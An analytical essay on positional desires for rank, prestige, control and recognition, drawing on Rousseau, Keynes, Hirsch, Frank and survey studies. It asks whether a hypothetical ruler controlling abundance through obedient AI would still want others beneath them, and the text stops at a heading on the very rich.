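# Status, Dominance and the Desires That Material Abundance Cannot Satisfy

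## The question and its terms

A positional desire is a desire about one's place relative to other people, such as wanting to be the richest family in the village or wanting the village's admiration or obedience. Producing more for everyone satisfies hunger, but it does not by itself satisfy a positional desire. Philosophers have written about such desires since at least the eighteenth century, and economists took them up in the twentieth to explain why people in rich countries kept competing when they already had plenty. These desires also bear on how everyone else would live under a future ruler who had everything machines can make.

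Material abundance is a condition in which machines make reproducible goods and services at almost no cost. Food, medicine, housing and software are reproducible because a second copy serves as well as the first. A post-scarcity ruler is a person or small group with lasting control of a materially abundant society, exercised through AI that obeys them. Such a ruler needs far less from other people than past rulers did. A king needed peasants to grow grain and soldiers to fight, which gave him a reason to exploit them but also to keep them alive. Machines that farm, fight and keep accounts remove both reasons. The ruler would then want things from people mostly for their own sake. No such ruler exists, and the description is idealised, because land and energy would stay finite and the members of a ruling group would still have to deal with each other. But setting aside the material motives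 for ruling makes the other motives easier to examine.

This ruler could feed, house and cure everyone at almost no cost. Would the ruler do it, or still want other people beneath them?

The hopeful answer starts from the fact that self-interested wants can be satisfied. A person can eat only so many dinners, and past some point another mansion adds almost nothing. Suppose a ruler controls a million units of output, satisfies every private want with a thousand, and could give everyone else a comfortable life for ten thousand. Even faint goodwill would then be enough, since the ruler would not notice the loss. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports a strong version of this argument, in which only altruistic preferences are left to satisfy once abundance has met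 the self-interested ones. It replies that people could have, or develop, wants that keep growing nearly in proportion to their resources. For example, someone who wants to own as many stars as possible always gains from owning another.

Rank gives a different reason for doubt, which applies even to a ruler with modest appetites. If a hundred people are ordered by wealth and every fortune grows tenfold, there is still one first place, and fifty people are still in the lower half. Machines cannot make a second first place, so a person who wants to stand above others gains nothing from growth that everyone shares equally. Generosity may also have a drawback for the ruler, because a gift that leaves the ruler with no fewer goods can still bring other people closer. How much that matters depends on whether the ruler cares about the order of places, the ratio between fortunes or the size of the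 gap.

### Rousseau, Keynes and Hirsch

The argument from rank is at least as old as Rousseau's *On Inequality* (1755), which gave a conjectural history of how people who had once lived independently came to measure themselves against one another. Farming and metalworking made them depend on each other's labour, since the smith needed corn and the farmer needed iron. Wealth became more unequal because the strong and the skilful got more from their work. Wit, beauty, strength and skill now earned respect, so people had to have these qualities or pretend to. Ambition, Rousseau wrote, came "not so much from real want as from the desire to surpass others".

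Towards the end Rousseau made the claim that matters most for a ruler with material abundance. The rich and powerful, he wrote, value what they enjoy "only in so far as others are destitute of it", and would cease to be happy "the moment the people ceased to be wretched", even if nothing in their own condition changed. This goes much further than saying that people like to be first. Someone who likes to be first can live happily among neighbours who are only a little less rich, but the rich whom Rousseau describes need neighbours who are poor. A post-scarcity ruler of that type would have a reason to withhold medicine that cost nothing to make. Rousseau wrote that he "could prove" the claim but that the details would fill a considerable work. Since he did not argue for it at any length, it is safest to treat it as a hypothesis about some powerful people.

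Rousseau also thought that a taste for command grows with use. In his account, the wealthy had hardly begun to enjoy command when they set their old slaves to capturing new ones. Much of the cruelty in his history comes from need. The rich could not do without other people's services, so they had to deceive or frighten people into providing them, and each man "became in some degree a slave" in becoming a master. A ruler with obedient machines would not have that need, and so would have one less motive for ill-treatment. The habit of comparison and the taste for command do not depend on that need in the same way.

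Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, divided human needs in a similar way but reached a far more cheerful conclusion. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, and relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they", but thought that absolute needs had a limit, which people might reach sooner than they supposed. Writing at the start of the Depression, he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Barring major wars and a large growth in population, he concluded, the economic problem could be solved, or nearly so, in that time.

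That conclusion rests on the absolute needs alone. Keynes set aside the insatiable needs in a single sentence, although they are the ones that would matter to a ruler whose other needs were met. He predicted that some people would go on blindly pursuing wealth, but that the rest would no longer have any obligation "to applaud and encourage them", because accumulation would have lost its social use. Withholding applause is a sensible remedy for a millionaire who craves it, but it is less use against a ruler with lasting control, who can order people to applaud. Keynes also made an early form of the argument that abundance makes generosity cheap. He thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue them for oneself. He did not say what would move people to do so, and he thought that most of the idle rich of his own day had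 failed "disastrously" to find a good use for their freedom.

The modern vocabulary comes from *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) by Fred Hirsch, a financial journalist turned economist. In the central passage, quoted in Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch defines the material economy as output for which labour productivity can keep rising, including any service that machines can take over without customers finding it worse. The positional economy covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or that crowding spoils. Old Masters are scarce because nobody can paint more of them, and people enjoy a status symbol because few others have it. An undiscovered resort loses its charm as visitors find it, even if the bay is as beautiful as before.

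Hirsch used the distinction to explain why growth disappoints. Once people have food, clothing and shelter, they turn to suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs, where extra income mostly intensifies the competition. People compete for jobs by staying in school longer, so everyone studies for more years to reach the same number of leading positions.

Material abundance amounts to Hirsch's material economy taken to its limit, and it would shrink the positional economy somewhat. Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1958 contrasted "democratic wealth", which everyone can have, with "oligarchic wealth", which only a minority can ever have. Harrod's examples of oligarchic wealth included mansions and private parks, which take a large staff to run. If machines did the gardening and cleaning, many more people could keep a mansion, at least where there was land for one, but the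 best address in New York would stay as scarce as it is now.

Hirsch never gave a one-sentence definition of a positional good, and later writers have used the term in at least three ways. Tyssedal reads him as meaning scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. The economist Robert Frank means goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others in the same category. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods whose worth to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. The useful definition for questions about a ruler's motives is close to Brighouse and Swift's: a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it or none. Scarcity alone does not make a good positional in this sense, and Tyssedal suggests the plainer name "fixed supply goods" for Hirsch's class.

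Hirsch's example of the foreshore, the strip of land that gives access to the sea, shows why the difference matters. A ruler who loves swimming can take the finest beach in the world once and be content while everyone else is fed, housed and cured. The loss to others is real but small. A ruler who loves being the only person with a beach has to keep everyone else off all the other beaches permanently. Machines cannot make more of what either ruler wants, but only the second has a reason to deprive people of what would otherwise be free.

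### Four desires

People often use "status" or "power" to refer to several desires that require different things from other people. Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. It does not include being feared or owning the most.

The desire for rank in possessions is the simplest of these desires. A man is delighted with his new car until his neighbour parks a better one beside it, though his own car has not changed. Donald Hirsch, in *Note Biografiche*, a memorial page about his father Fred, points to children's toys. Between 1968 and 1995 the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on toys, and by 1995 they were spending about seven times as much as the poorest fifth. The figures alone do not establish rivalry, since rich parents may simply like buying toys. For evidence of rivalry, Hirsch relies on what anyone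 can see in a secondary-school playground.

Prestige is standing that others grant freely because they value a person's skill, knowledge or generosity. The colleague everybody consults when a machine breaks down has prestige, often with a modest salary and no authority over anyone. A person can have prestige without others being poor, as long as those others can tell good work from bad and are free to say which is which.

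To want control over people is to want them to do what one decides. An office manager who makes staff ask permission to leave ten minutes early, on days when there is no work to do, gets some satisfaction that has nothing to do with the work. Control often rests on dominance, which is standing held or sought through force, threats or control over what others need. The manager's staff comply because the manager signs off their pay. Of the four desires, this one most directly affects the freedom of the people subject to it, because someone who can refuse without penalty is not under control.

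Recognition means being acknowledged as a person of worth by someone whose judgement one respects. If a grown daughter wants her father to take her seriously as an adult and he will not, compliments from strangers do not make up for it. Unlike the other three, recognition does not require anyone to rank above anyone else, and two friends can recognise each other fully as equals. The desire for it still concerns one's place in relation to others, and no quantity of goods can satisfy it.

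Rousseau had already separated most of these when he listed the privileges that make up social inequality: being richer, more honoured, more powerful, or able to exact obedience. He also wrote that an adult son owes his father respect but not obedience, and that gratitude is a duty "but not a right to be exacted".

A person can easily satisfy some of these desires without the others. A lottery winner can have the largest house in town and no prestige. A prison guard can control men who despise him and go home to a small flat. A feared ruler may have both possessions and control while nobody respects him, and he may not know it, since frightened people pretend to respect him. Rousseau believed that all other distinctions reduce to wealth in the end, because it changes hands most readily and so people use it to buy the rest. Material abundance would weaken the link between wealth and the other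 distinctions. If everyone can have almost any reproducible thing for the asking, a gift of such things wins little honour or obedience, and a ruler who wanted either would have to earn it or control who can get these things.

### What abundance leaves scarce

The top places in any ranking stay scarce because, as Frank writes in a line that Tyssedal quotes, they are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". People can invent new rankings so that more of them come first in something, but they cannot add a first place to a ranking that a ruler already cares about.

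Unique objects and sites also stay scarce. Machines could make flawless copies of a Rembrandt for nothing, but there would still be only one canvas that Rembrandt painted. Donald Hirsch gives a real example of such copying: when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it would put all its course materials on the web for anyone to use, it emphasised that this was not the same as an MIT education, which only a limited number of fee-paying students could have. Natural land is less strictly limited than original paintings, because enough rewilding creates more of it in the long run. Hirsch's father, Fred, treated many limits as holding only for the short or medium term.

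The scarcity of other people's time and attention affects everyone, not only collectors. Each person has twenty-four hours in a day, and every hour they spend waiting on a ruler leaves one less for their own purposes. A ruler who wants ten thousand human attendants takes a large part of ten thousand lives, whereas taking a painting barely changes anyone else's day. Machines can imitate an attentive audience with very few resources. Whether that is enough depends on whether the ruler wants only to feel listened to or wants actual people to listen.

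Free judgement is the hardest of these to obtain by force. A ruler can command someone's presence, labour and words, but admiration and recognition are worth having because the other person could have withheld them, and a command removes that possibility. A ruler who wanted them and could tell them from flattery would have to leave at least some people free enough to think badly of him.

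## Why growth does not satisfy a desire for rank

A ruler's concern with the order of places, the ratio between fortunes or the size of the gap can be written as a formula. Let c be a person's own consumption and m the average consumption of everyone else:

- Rank: u(c) + a · (share of people below me)
- Ratio: ln c + b · ln(c/m)
- Difference: v(c − d·m)

The functions u and v increase with their inputs, and the positive numbers a, b and d measure how much the person cares about position. In the rank form, a person enjoys their own consumption and each person they are ahead of, and being ahead by a cent counts as much as being ahead by a million dollars. In the ratio form, only the person's multiple of the average counts, so having twice the average feels the same in a poor village as in a rich city. The difference form subtracts d times what others have from what the person has. If d is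 1, someone with 30 among people who have 20 feels like someone with 10 who compares themselves with nobody.

Suppose a ruler consumes 1,000 units and everyone else consumes 10 each.

| What the ruler compares | At the start | Everyone ten times richer | Only the others ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people below | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple of the average | 100 | 100 | 10 |
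| Gap above the average (d = 1) | 990 | 9,900 | 900 |

When everyone's consumption rises tenfold, the positional part of the rank and ratio forms does not change. The ruler still gains a little as an ordinary consumer. Under the ratio form, this gain is ln 10, or about 2.3, the same as for someone who never compares themselves with others. Under the rank form, it is the increase in u, which is close to zero for a ruler whose private wants are already met.

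Proportional growth does widen the gap, so a ruler who cares about the gap likes such growth. If machines gave everyone the same extra 5,000 units, the gap would stay at 990 and a ruler with d = 1 would feel no gain. People at the bottom who care about the gap can lose from growth. Someone with 5 units when the average is 10 is 5 below it, and after tenfold growth they are 50 below it.

For everyone else, the more important case is the one in which only they get richer. The ratio form can be rewritten as (1 + b)·ln c − b·ln m, where the last term represents a direct dislike of other people's gains. Each doubling of the average lowers this ruler's utility by b·ln 2, even if nobody comes close to overtaking the ruler. The difference form includes a similar dislike, but the rank form does not. A ruler who cares only about rank loses nothing when everyone else's consumption rises from 10 to 900,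 as long as the ruler stays ahead.

A person may also feel differently about people above and people below. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, gives separate weights to the gap with those above and the gap with those below. Some people in his model are rivalrous, meaning they dislike having others above them and enjoy having others below. Others are averse to inequality and dislike both, the second out of something like guilt. Only the second weight matters for a ruler with nobody above, who will resent other people's gains if rivalrous and welcome them if averse to inequality. The model allows either kind of ruler, so deciding between them requires evidence about actual people.

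### The race in visible goods

A desire for rank changes how people spend, because others can judge them only by what they see. Frank, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), starts from the fact that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. In his model, people divide their income between visible and unseen goods and care about their rank in the visible ones. Spending an extra thousand dollars on a car raises its owner's rank as well as buying a better car, so everyone spends more on cars, and less on insurance, than they would if nobody were looking. Because everyone does this, their ranks stay the same and they all have worse insurance. They would all be better off if they cut back on cars together in a way that kept their ranks the same.

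The race occurs only if people care about position more in some things than in others. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people, he reports, take the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most take the four weeks. If people cared equally about relative housing and relative leisure, those who worked longer to buy a bigger house would lose as much position in leisure as they gained in housing, and there would be no race. A 2007 Swedish survey, reported in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found the same split within a single purchase. On average, people cared a great deal about how their car compared with others', and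 much less about how its safety compared.

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model this race in a population with unequal incomes, using methods from auction theory. Starting from the poorest person, who has nobody to stay ahead of, each person spends enough on a visible good to stay ahead of those just below. Everyone spends too much on it. In a richer society almost everyone spends even more, and people are worse off at each level of income. The 2002 version made the stronger claim that people in a more affluent society also spend a larger share of their income on display. For example, a teacher who earns 50,000 has a middling car on a street where most people earn the same. If her neighbours' incomes rise to 80,000, her car becomes one of the worst on the street, and she has to spend more to avoid coming last.

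Growth can still make everyone better off. The teacher's income stayed the same while others' rose, but in general growth hers would rise too. *Status, affluence, and inequality* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) compares people who hold the same rank before and after incomes change. If all incomes rise and the gaps between them do not shrink, everyone is better off, because it is harder to overtake someone who is further ahead. Multiplying all incomes by ten meets that condition. But when the poorest gain and move closer to the people above them, competition increases, and the middle can end up worse off even though they are richer. Suppose the incomes of the poor rise from 10 to 45 and those of the middle from 50 to 55. The middle's lead falls from 40 to 10, so they have to spend more to keep their place. A generous ruler could run into the same problem, since giving everyone similar incomes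 would leave many people close together, each able to overtake many others by spending slightly more on display.

The rank models imply that extra spending by the rich cannot affect anyone beneath them, because people defend their place only against those below. The evidence does not support this. *The Mcmansion Effect* combines survey answers about housing with data on three million suburban houses in the United States. After builders put up very large houses in a county, existing homeowners there became less satisfied with their own houses, though not with their neighbourhoods, and the effect depended on the big houses being visible from the road. Frank notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that theories that leave out social comparison would predict. Cheaper mortgages or changing tastes could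 account for part of that growth, so the satisfaction data are better evidence. Hopkins cites one study that tested concern about rank alone against concern about distance from others, and a mixture of the two fitted its data best.

When people care about the size of the gap between themselves and others, those at the top and those at the bottom have different interests in agreeing to spend less on display. Hopkins compares display by the rich to a factory that pollutes a river and harms only those downstream. If people mind only those above them, the richest person is not harmed by anyone's display and would lose by having to cut back. Everyone, including the richest, gains from a general agreement to spend less only if people also enjoy being above others.

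### What a contest for first place burns

The waste is easiest to calculate for two people. Suppose two equals each value the same top place at 4 units. Each spends money on display without knowing what the other will spend. The bigger spender gets the place, and neither gets any money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest.

When two people compete for a place worth 4, and the higher spender wins but neither gets their money back, no fixed amount is a safe choice. If one is known to spend 1, the other can win by spending slightly more, so the first should spend slightly more again. Once one is spending nearly 4, the other does better to spend nothing, and then the first has spent far more than necessary. In the stable outcome, each picks an amount at random, with everything from 0 to 4 equally likely. Against such a rival, a person who spends x wins with probability x/4, so the expected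 prize is 4 times x/4, or x, the same as the amount spent. Every amount from 0 to 4 therefore breaks even on average, and neither person can do better by switching to another. Each spends 2 on average, so together they spend 4, the full value of the place. If they had tossed a coin, each would have had an even chance of winning and neither would have spent anything.

Growth does not help these two. If incomes rise tenfold and each would now pay up to 40 for the place, each spends 20 on average and together they waste 40. But what they would pay need not rise exactly tenfold, because it depends on how quickly the value of extra ordinary consumption falls. In the rank form, suppose a person with an income of 100 would give up 4 for the top place. If ordinary consumption is worth ln c, they would give up the same fraction at every income, so at an income of 1,000 they would pay 40. If it is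 instead worth −1/c, which rises towards a ceiling as c grows, they would pay about 294. In that case, the closer people get to having enough of everything else, the larger the share of income they will put into the contest. Keynes's forecast that absolute needs would reach a limit therefore gives a reason to expect relative needs to take up more of people's money afterwards.

Contests use up far fewer resources when the contestants are unequal. If the place is worth 40 to one person and 4 to the other, the weaker one usually does not compete. By the same reasoning, the two together spend only 2.2 on average, and the stronger one almost always wins. A ruler whom nobody could hope to match would hold first place while spending almost nothing, and the contests that used up the most resources would be between people of about the same standing.

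Frank describes job candidates who buy expensive suits to look better than the other applicants, but whose chances don't change when they all do it. Other contests for status benefit people who are not in them, according to an argument by the economist Roger Congleton that Henderson reports in *some status games are worth playing*. If two rich families compete to build the better hospital, neither may gain on the other, but the patients get two hospitals, which we would count as waste if we considered only the families.

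### Goods that nobody can make more of

Growth does not add to the fixed-supply goods that Fred Hirsch wrote about. *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services* (Frank, 1996) gives a simple case. If everyone wants a home with a view and one home in ten has a view, those homes go to the richest tenth, "no matter how much everyone earns".

The effect on the price depends on how willing people are to accept a substitute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people shift their purchases from one good to another when the relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose people spend 10 per cent of their income on land with a view and 90 per cent on machine-made goods, and the output of those goods then rises tenfold while the amount of land stays the same.

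With an elasticity of one half, the land becomes a hundred times as expensive in terms of machine-made goods, and its share of spending rises from 10 to about 53 per cent. After another tenfold rise in output, the share is about 92 per cent. With an elasticity of one, the price rises tenfold and the share stays at 10 per cent. With an elasticity of two, the price roughly triples, but people switch from land to other goods so readily that its share falls to about 3 per cent. The price of the fixed good rises in all three cases, but its share of spending grows only if the elasticity is below one, meaning that people do not readily accept reproducible goods in its place.

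The condition fails if copies are good enough. Someone who likes looking at the sea may be happy with a very good screen, and cheap screens would take spending away from the coast. Someone who wants a sea view because the neighbours have none will not accept a screen that the neighbours can also have. A desire for rank therefore lowers the elasticity by itself, most of all for the goods that people use to show rank.

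New inventions can also stop the share from rising. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on the economics of advanced AI, Imas expects spending to move from whatever becomes cheap to whatever stays scarce. He compares this with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now employs under 2 per cent. He relies on a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes only about a quarter of such shifts to falling relative prices and most of the rest to people wanting different things as they get richer. The elasticity is therefore only part of the explanation, since people may want more sea views simply because they are richer.

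The economist Philip Trammell objected, in a comment on the essay, that growth also brings new kinds of goods. He wrote that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero because people invented other things to buy. The calculation about land assumes that the list of machine-made goods stays the same, which it would not over a long period. Growth in the supply of existing goods raises the share of spending that goes to coastal land, but new goods may lower it, depending on how good they are.

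Paying more for land is not wasteful in the way that the contest is, because the money goes to the landowner and the land is still there. But if a ruler owned all the fixed goods and rented them out, people would pay the ruler a growing share of their income as they became richer, and no more of them would have a view.

### Whether people can invent new hierarchies

The race and the contest both had only one ranking, but people can add others. A person who is unremarkable at work may be the best fly-fisherman in the county, and people there can start caring about fly-fishing without anyone having to give anything up.

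The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that self-esteem rests on comparison. His example is a man in a remote mountain village who can sink 15 of 150 jump shots when his neighbours can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good at basketball until a professional star arrives. Nozick thought that making people equal in one respect would not help much, because they would start comparing themselves in another. He thought it would be better for a society to have no common view of which qualities matter, so that each person could give most weight to something they do fairly well.

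*Status Pivoting* (2020), a study of consumers, found that people who feel outranked in one area often turn to another where they believe they do better than the higher-status person, and then display their success there. Frank argues that people can also choose whom to compare themselves with. In his account of the labour market, workers sort themselves into firms according to how much they care about local rank. Someone who wants to be the best in the office accepts less pay than their work is worth, and the people lower down get more than theirs is worth. The top person is in effect buying rank from colleagues who would rather have the money. Frank cites the narrow spread of wages inside firms as evidence.

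Nozick's remedy of adding new ladders works only if people disagree about which ladders matter. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *The Model to Beat*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that if people's outcomes depend on their percentile rank, the total is the same whether they compare themselves with the whole world or only with their own community. Adding ladders does not change this if everyone weights the ladders the same way. Suppose one friend is better at chess and the other at cooking. If both care equally about chess and cooking, each is ahead in one and behind in the other, so on average they gain nothing from the second skill. If the chess player cares mainly about chess and the cook about cooking, both feel ahead.

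People are not entirely free to choose which status games matter. *Against the case against zero-sum positionality*, in PopMatters, quotes Will Wilkinson as saying that a family can always opt out, for instance by moving somewhere quiet with cheap houses and good schools. It replies that some status games count for more than others and that society, not the individual, decides which. Frank adds a practical obstacle to opting out, which is that a family that stops keeping pace with its neighbours' housing may have to send its children to a worse school. Material abundance would weaken this obstacle, since machines could make good teaching cheap. For ordinary people, then, inventing new status games should work better in a rich society than it does now, provided that what they need does not depend on their rank in someone else's game.

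Letting people seek rank in separate groups may work less well for a single ruler. Frank thinks that people care most about their rank among those near them. If this is true of rulers, a ruler will watch a few close associates and care little how well distant millions live, which would be good for those millions. But someone who wants to be first in the whole society cannot satisfy that desire by joining a smaller group. Such a ruler may also see people who excel in other fields as rivals, because a singer whom everyone adores outranks the ruler in something everyone cares about. Nero, for example, competed in singing and chariot racing himself. According to Suetonius, he fell from his chariot at Olympia and did not finish the race, but the judges crowned him anyway.

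A ruler who minded the singer's standing could refuse the singer a stage or insist that everyone honour rank at court above any other kind. That would restore the common view of what matters that Nozick wanted a society to do without. The ruler also would not have to buy rank, as the star in Frank's office does. The star's colleagues can quit, so the firm has to pay them extra to accept a lower rank, but people who cannot leave a society have no such bargaining power.

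## How strong the desire for rank is, and whether it fades among the very rich

The models of rank, ratio and gap describe what follows if people care about their position, but not how much they care or whether they care less once they have plenty. Researchers have studied both questions with surveys, laboratory groups, tax records and questionnaires for millionaires. The evidence is fairly good for ordinary people and thin for the rich, and nobody has studied a person with anything like the resources of a post-scarcity ruler.

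### Respect, and more respect than others get

Psychologists disagree about whether the desire for status, or the respect of others, is a basic motive or derives from another, such as the wish to belong. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields. They counted a motive as fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it drives many kinds of behaviour, if it does not derive from another motive, and if it appears across cultures, ages, genders and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status meets all four conditions. People's self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them, and people watch their standing closely and react strongly to threats to it.

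The review covers only respect that others give willingly. It leaves out studies of dominance, noting that few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. It also separates respect from money, citing a university research group in which standing depended on technical skill and not on income. A fortune wins respect only among people with smaller ones, so two equally rich neighbours do not impress each other. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, a later set of five studies, similarly found that the respect people received predicted their self-esteem better than their socioeconomic position did. If that holds for rulers too, being the richest would be a poor substitute for being respected.

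People can want respect without wanting more of it than others get. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, imagine a scientific team that defers to its best theorist on hypotheses, its best statistician on analysis and its best writer on the write-up, so that everyone has about the same standing. They ran two studies to test whether people would be content with an arrangement like this.

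In the laboratory study, 226 students in groups of five filled in questionnaires about their personality and their skill at reading emotions. Each student then rated the others based on their scores, which the experimenters had invented. The experimenters also invented the ratings they reported back, telling each student that the group had given them either a 4 or a 6 out of 7 and that the other members had received an average of either 4 or 6. The students then reported their mood, self-esteem and life satisfaction, which the researchers combined into one measure of well-being.

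Students felt better when their own rating was higher and when the others' ratings were lower. Each effect accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in well-being. Students who had a 6 while the others had a 4 felt better than students in groups where everybody had a 6, but this result is borderline (p = .051, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty). Students in groups where everybody had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everybody had a 4 (p = .81). According to Anderson and Hildreth, this last result refutes the idea that people want respect for its own sake, regardless of how much others get.

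The data do not support so strong a conclusion. With about 56 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation between the two kinds of equal group. Students also had a practical reason to compare ratings, because they believed the ratings would help decide who led the next exercise, and a 6 among 6s gives no better chance of leading than a 4 among 4s. A student whose whole group had a 6 might also reasonably have concluded that the group marked generously. So students who wanted to lead, or who wanted meaningful praise, could have produced the same results without caring how well other people were regarded.

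In the second study, conducted online, 715 people chose between two imagined groups. In group A, a person's own status would be 5 out of 7 and the others' would average 6. In group B, the others' would average 4, and the person's own status would be one of seven values. Each person saw only one version.

The researchers summarised the answers as a degree of positionality, written γ (gamma). It is 0 for people who care only about their own level and 1 for people who care only about how that level compares. If c is a person's own status and m is the average status of the others, a person who finds the two groups equally attractive has

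γ = ln(c in B / c in A) / ln(m in B / m in A)

When group B offers a status of 4.08, for example, the numerator is ln(4.08/5), or −0.203, and the denominator is ln(4/6), or −0.405. Someone who is indifferent between the groups therefore has a γ of 0.5, and someone who prefers B has a higher γ. The formula is equivalent to the ratio form, with γ equal to b/(1 + b).

| Own status in B (others average 4) | γ if A and B seem equal | Preferred B | Expected to be happier in B |
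|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% | 29% |

The average γ was 0.52 based on which group people preferred and 0.56 based on which group they expected to be happier in. At 0.52, doubling everyone else's status feels like losing about 30 per cent of one's own.

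The individual rows are more informative than the average. In the first row, the person's own status is 5 under both options, yet a quarter of people chose A, where the others would be more respected than they were. In the last row, 27 per cent accepted a status of 3.33 instead of 5, although it left them just as far behind the others in proportion. Some of them may have cared about the size of the gap, which shrinks from 1 to 0.67, and some may have answered carelessly. The averaging method gives everyone in this 27 per cent a γ of 1, and they contribute about half of the 0.52, so the average could be a good deal too high.

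Most people also seem to have weighed how far ahead or behind they would be, not only whether they would be ahead. Choosing B puts a person above the average of the others in the rows down to 4.08, and below it from 3.67 on. If being ahead were all that mattered, support for B should have dropped sharply between those two rows. It fell from 53 to 44 per cent, about the same as the falls elsewhere in the table. This weakens the hope that a ruler who stayed in first place would not mind everyone else catching up.

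Earlier research had reached a milder conclusion. In 2012, Anderson, Robb Willer and others found that nearly everyone wanted to be highly respected but that many people preferred a middling or low rank, especially if they thought they had little to offer the group. A 2002 study by Tom Tyler and Steven Blader also suggested that people can want respect without wanting more than others get. Anderson and Hildreth object that the 2012 research measured the rank people felt obliged to take, and that Tyler and Blader measured status partly through other things, such as performance at school. The first objection has some force, because a weak player may turn down the captaincy out of manners while still wanting it. But such manners also keep many people from reaching for a rank they have not earned. They would restrain a ruler less, since a ruler can ignore the group's objections and may have a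 high opinion of their own contribution.

Surveys may also understate the desire for rank, because people who admit to it risk losing status. *Be careful what you wish for*, which reports five studies, found that people gave less status to those who seemed to want it strongly, mainly because they saw them as selfish. The penalty was smaller for those known to care about others. Anderson and Hildreth suspect that some of their online respondents played down their competitiveness for a similar reason. This would lower the estimate, but carelessness would raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

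### Relative and absolute income

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same either way. About half chose the first, giving up half the purchasing power they could have had to earn more than others.

The answers depended heavily on what people were asked about. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, and holidays were the least. In a 2005 survey by the same two researchers, health and safety were among the least positional, and people gave more positional answers about good things, such as eating out, than about bad ones, such as painful dental work. This counts against Rousseau's picture, at least for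 ordinary people, few of whom seem to want their neighbours to be ill so that they can feel healthy. A ruler with the same tastes would have little reason to hoard medicine, though they might hoard palaces.

These categories of goods overlap, however. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), whose method Anderson and Hildreth adapted, found that most people cared about both their relative and their absolute amounts. People cared somewhat about how their holidays and insurance compared with others', and they cared about the quality of their car and house as well as how these compared with their neighbours'.

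*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects much of this evidence, arguing that survey answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. For example, a nurse who is well paid by the standards of her own country may move to another where she earns three times as much but ranks near the bottom. Many people make such moves, and few move the other way to rank higher on less money. The example is not decisive, because the nurse may still compare herself with her old classmates, among whom she now ranks very high.

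Studies of well-being avoid hypothetical choices, but people with higher incomes usually have higher ranks too, which makes the effects of income and rank hard to separate. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore tried to separate them in 2010, using seven years of data from a large survey of British households. They ranked each person's income among those of similar people, such as people of the same age or level of education. This rank predicted satisfaction with life, and once the researchers had allowed for it, neither income itself nor the group's average income had any effect. People also gave more weight to those above them than to those below.

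Absolute income matters more in other data. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, used answers from 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher income was associated with fewer negative feelings in both absolute and relative terms, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive feelings. One reading is that money protects people from hardship whatever their neighbours have, while much of the pleasure of having money comes from comparison. If so, material abundance could remove a great deal of misery for everyone and still leave the pleasures of being ahead as scarce as before. However, the study covers one country at one point in time and cannot show that income caused the feelings.

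Norway's tax records had long been public, but looking someone up took some effort until 2001, when the records went online and anyone could find a neighbour's income in seconds. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) compared surveys from before and after the change, covering 1985 to 2013. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The widening was concentrated among people with better internet access, as would be expected if the website caused it.

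The website gave nobody more money, so the change must have come from people knowing more about who had what. They may have privately compared themselves with others, or treated the rich with more respect once they knew who was rich. The gap could have widened because the rich felt better, the poor felt worse, or both. When a gap grows by 29 per cent, the increase makes up about a fifth of the new total. Comparison must also have accounted for some of the original gap, so the Norwegian figures give a minimum estimate of how much position matters, and absolute income could matter too.

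### What happens near the top

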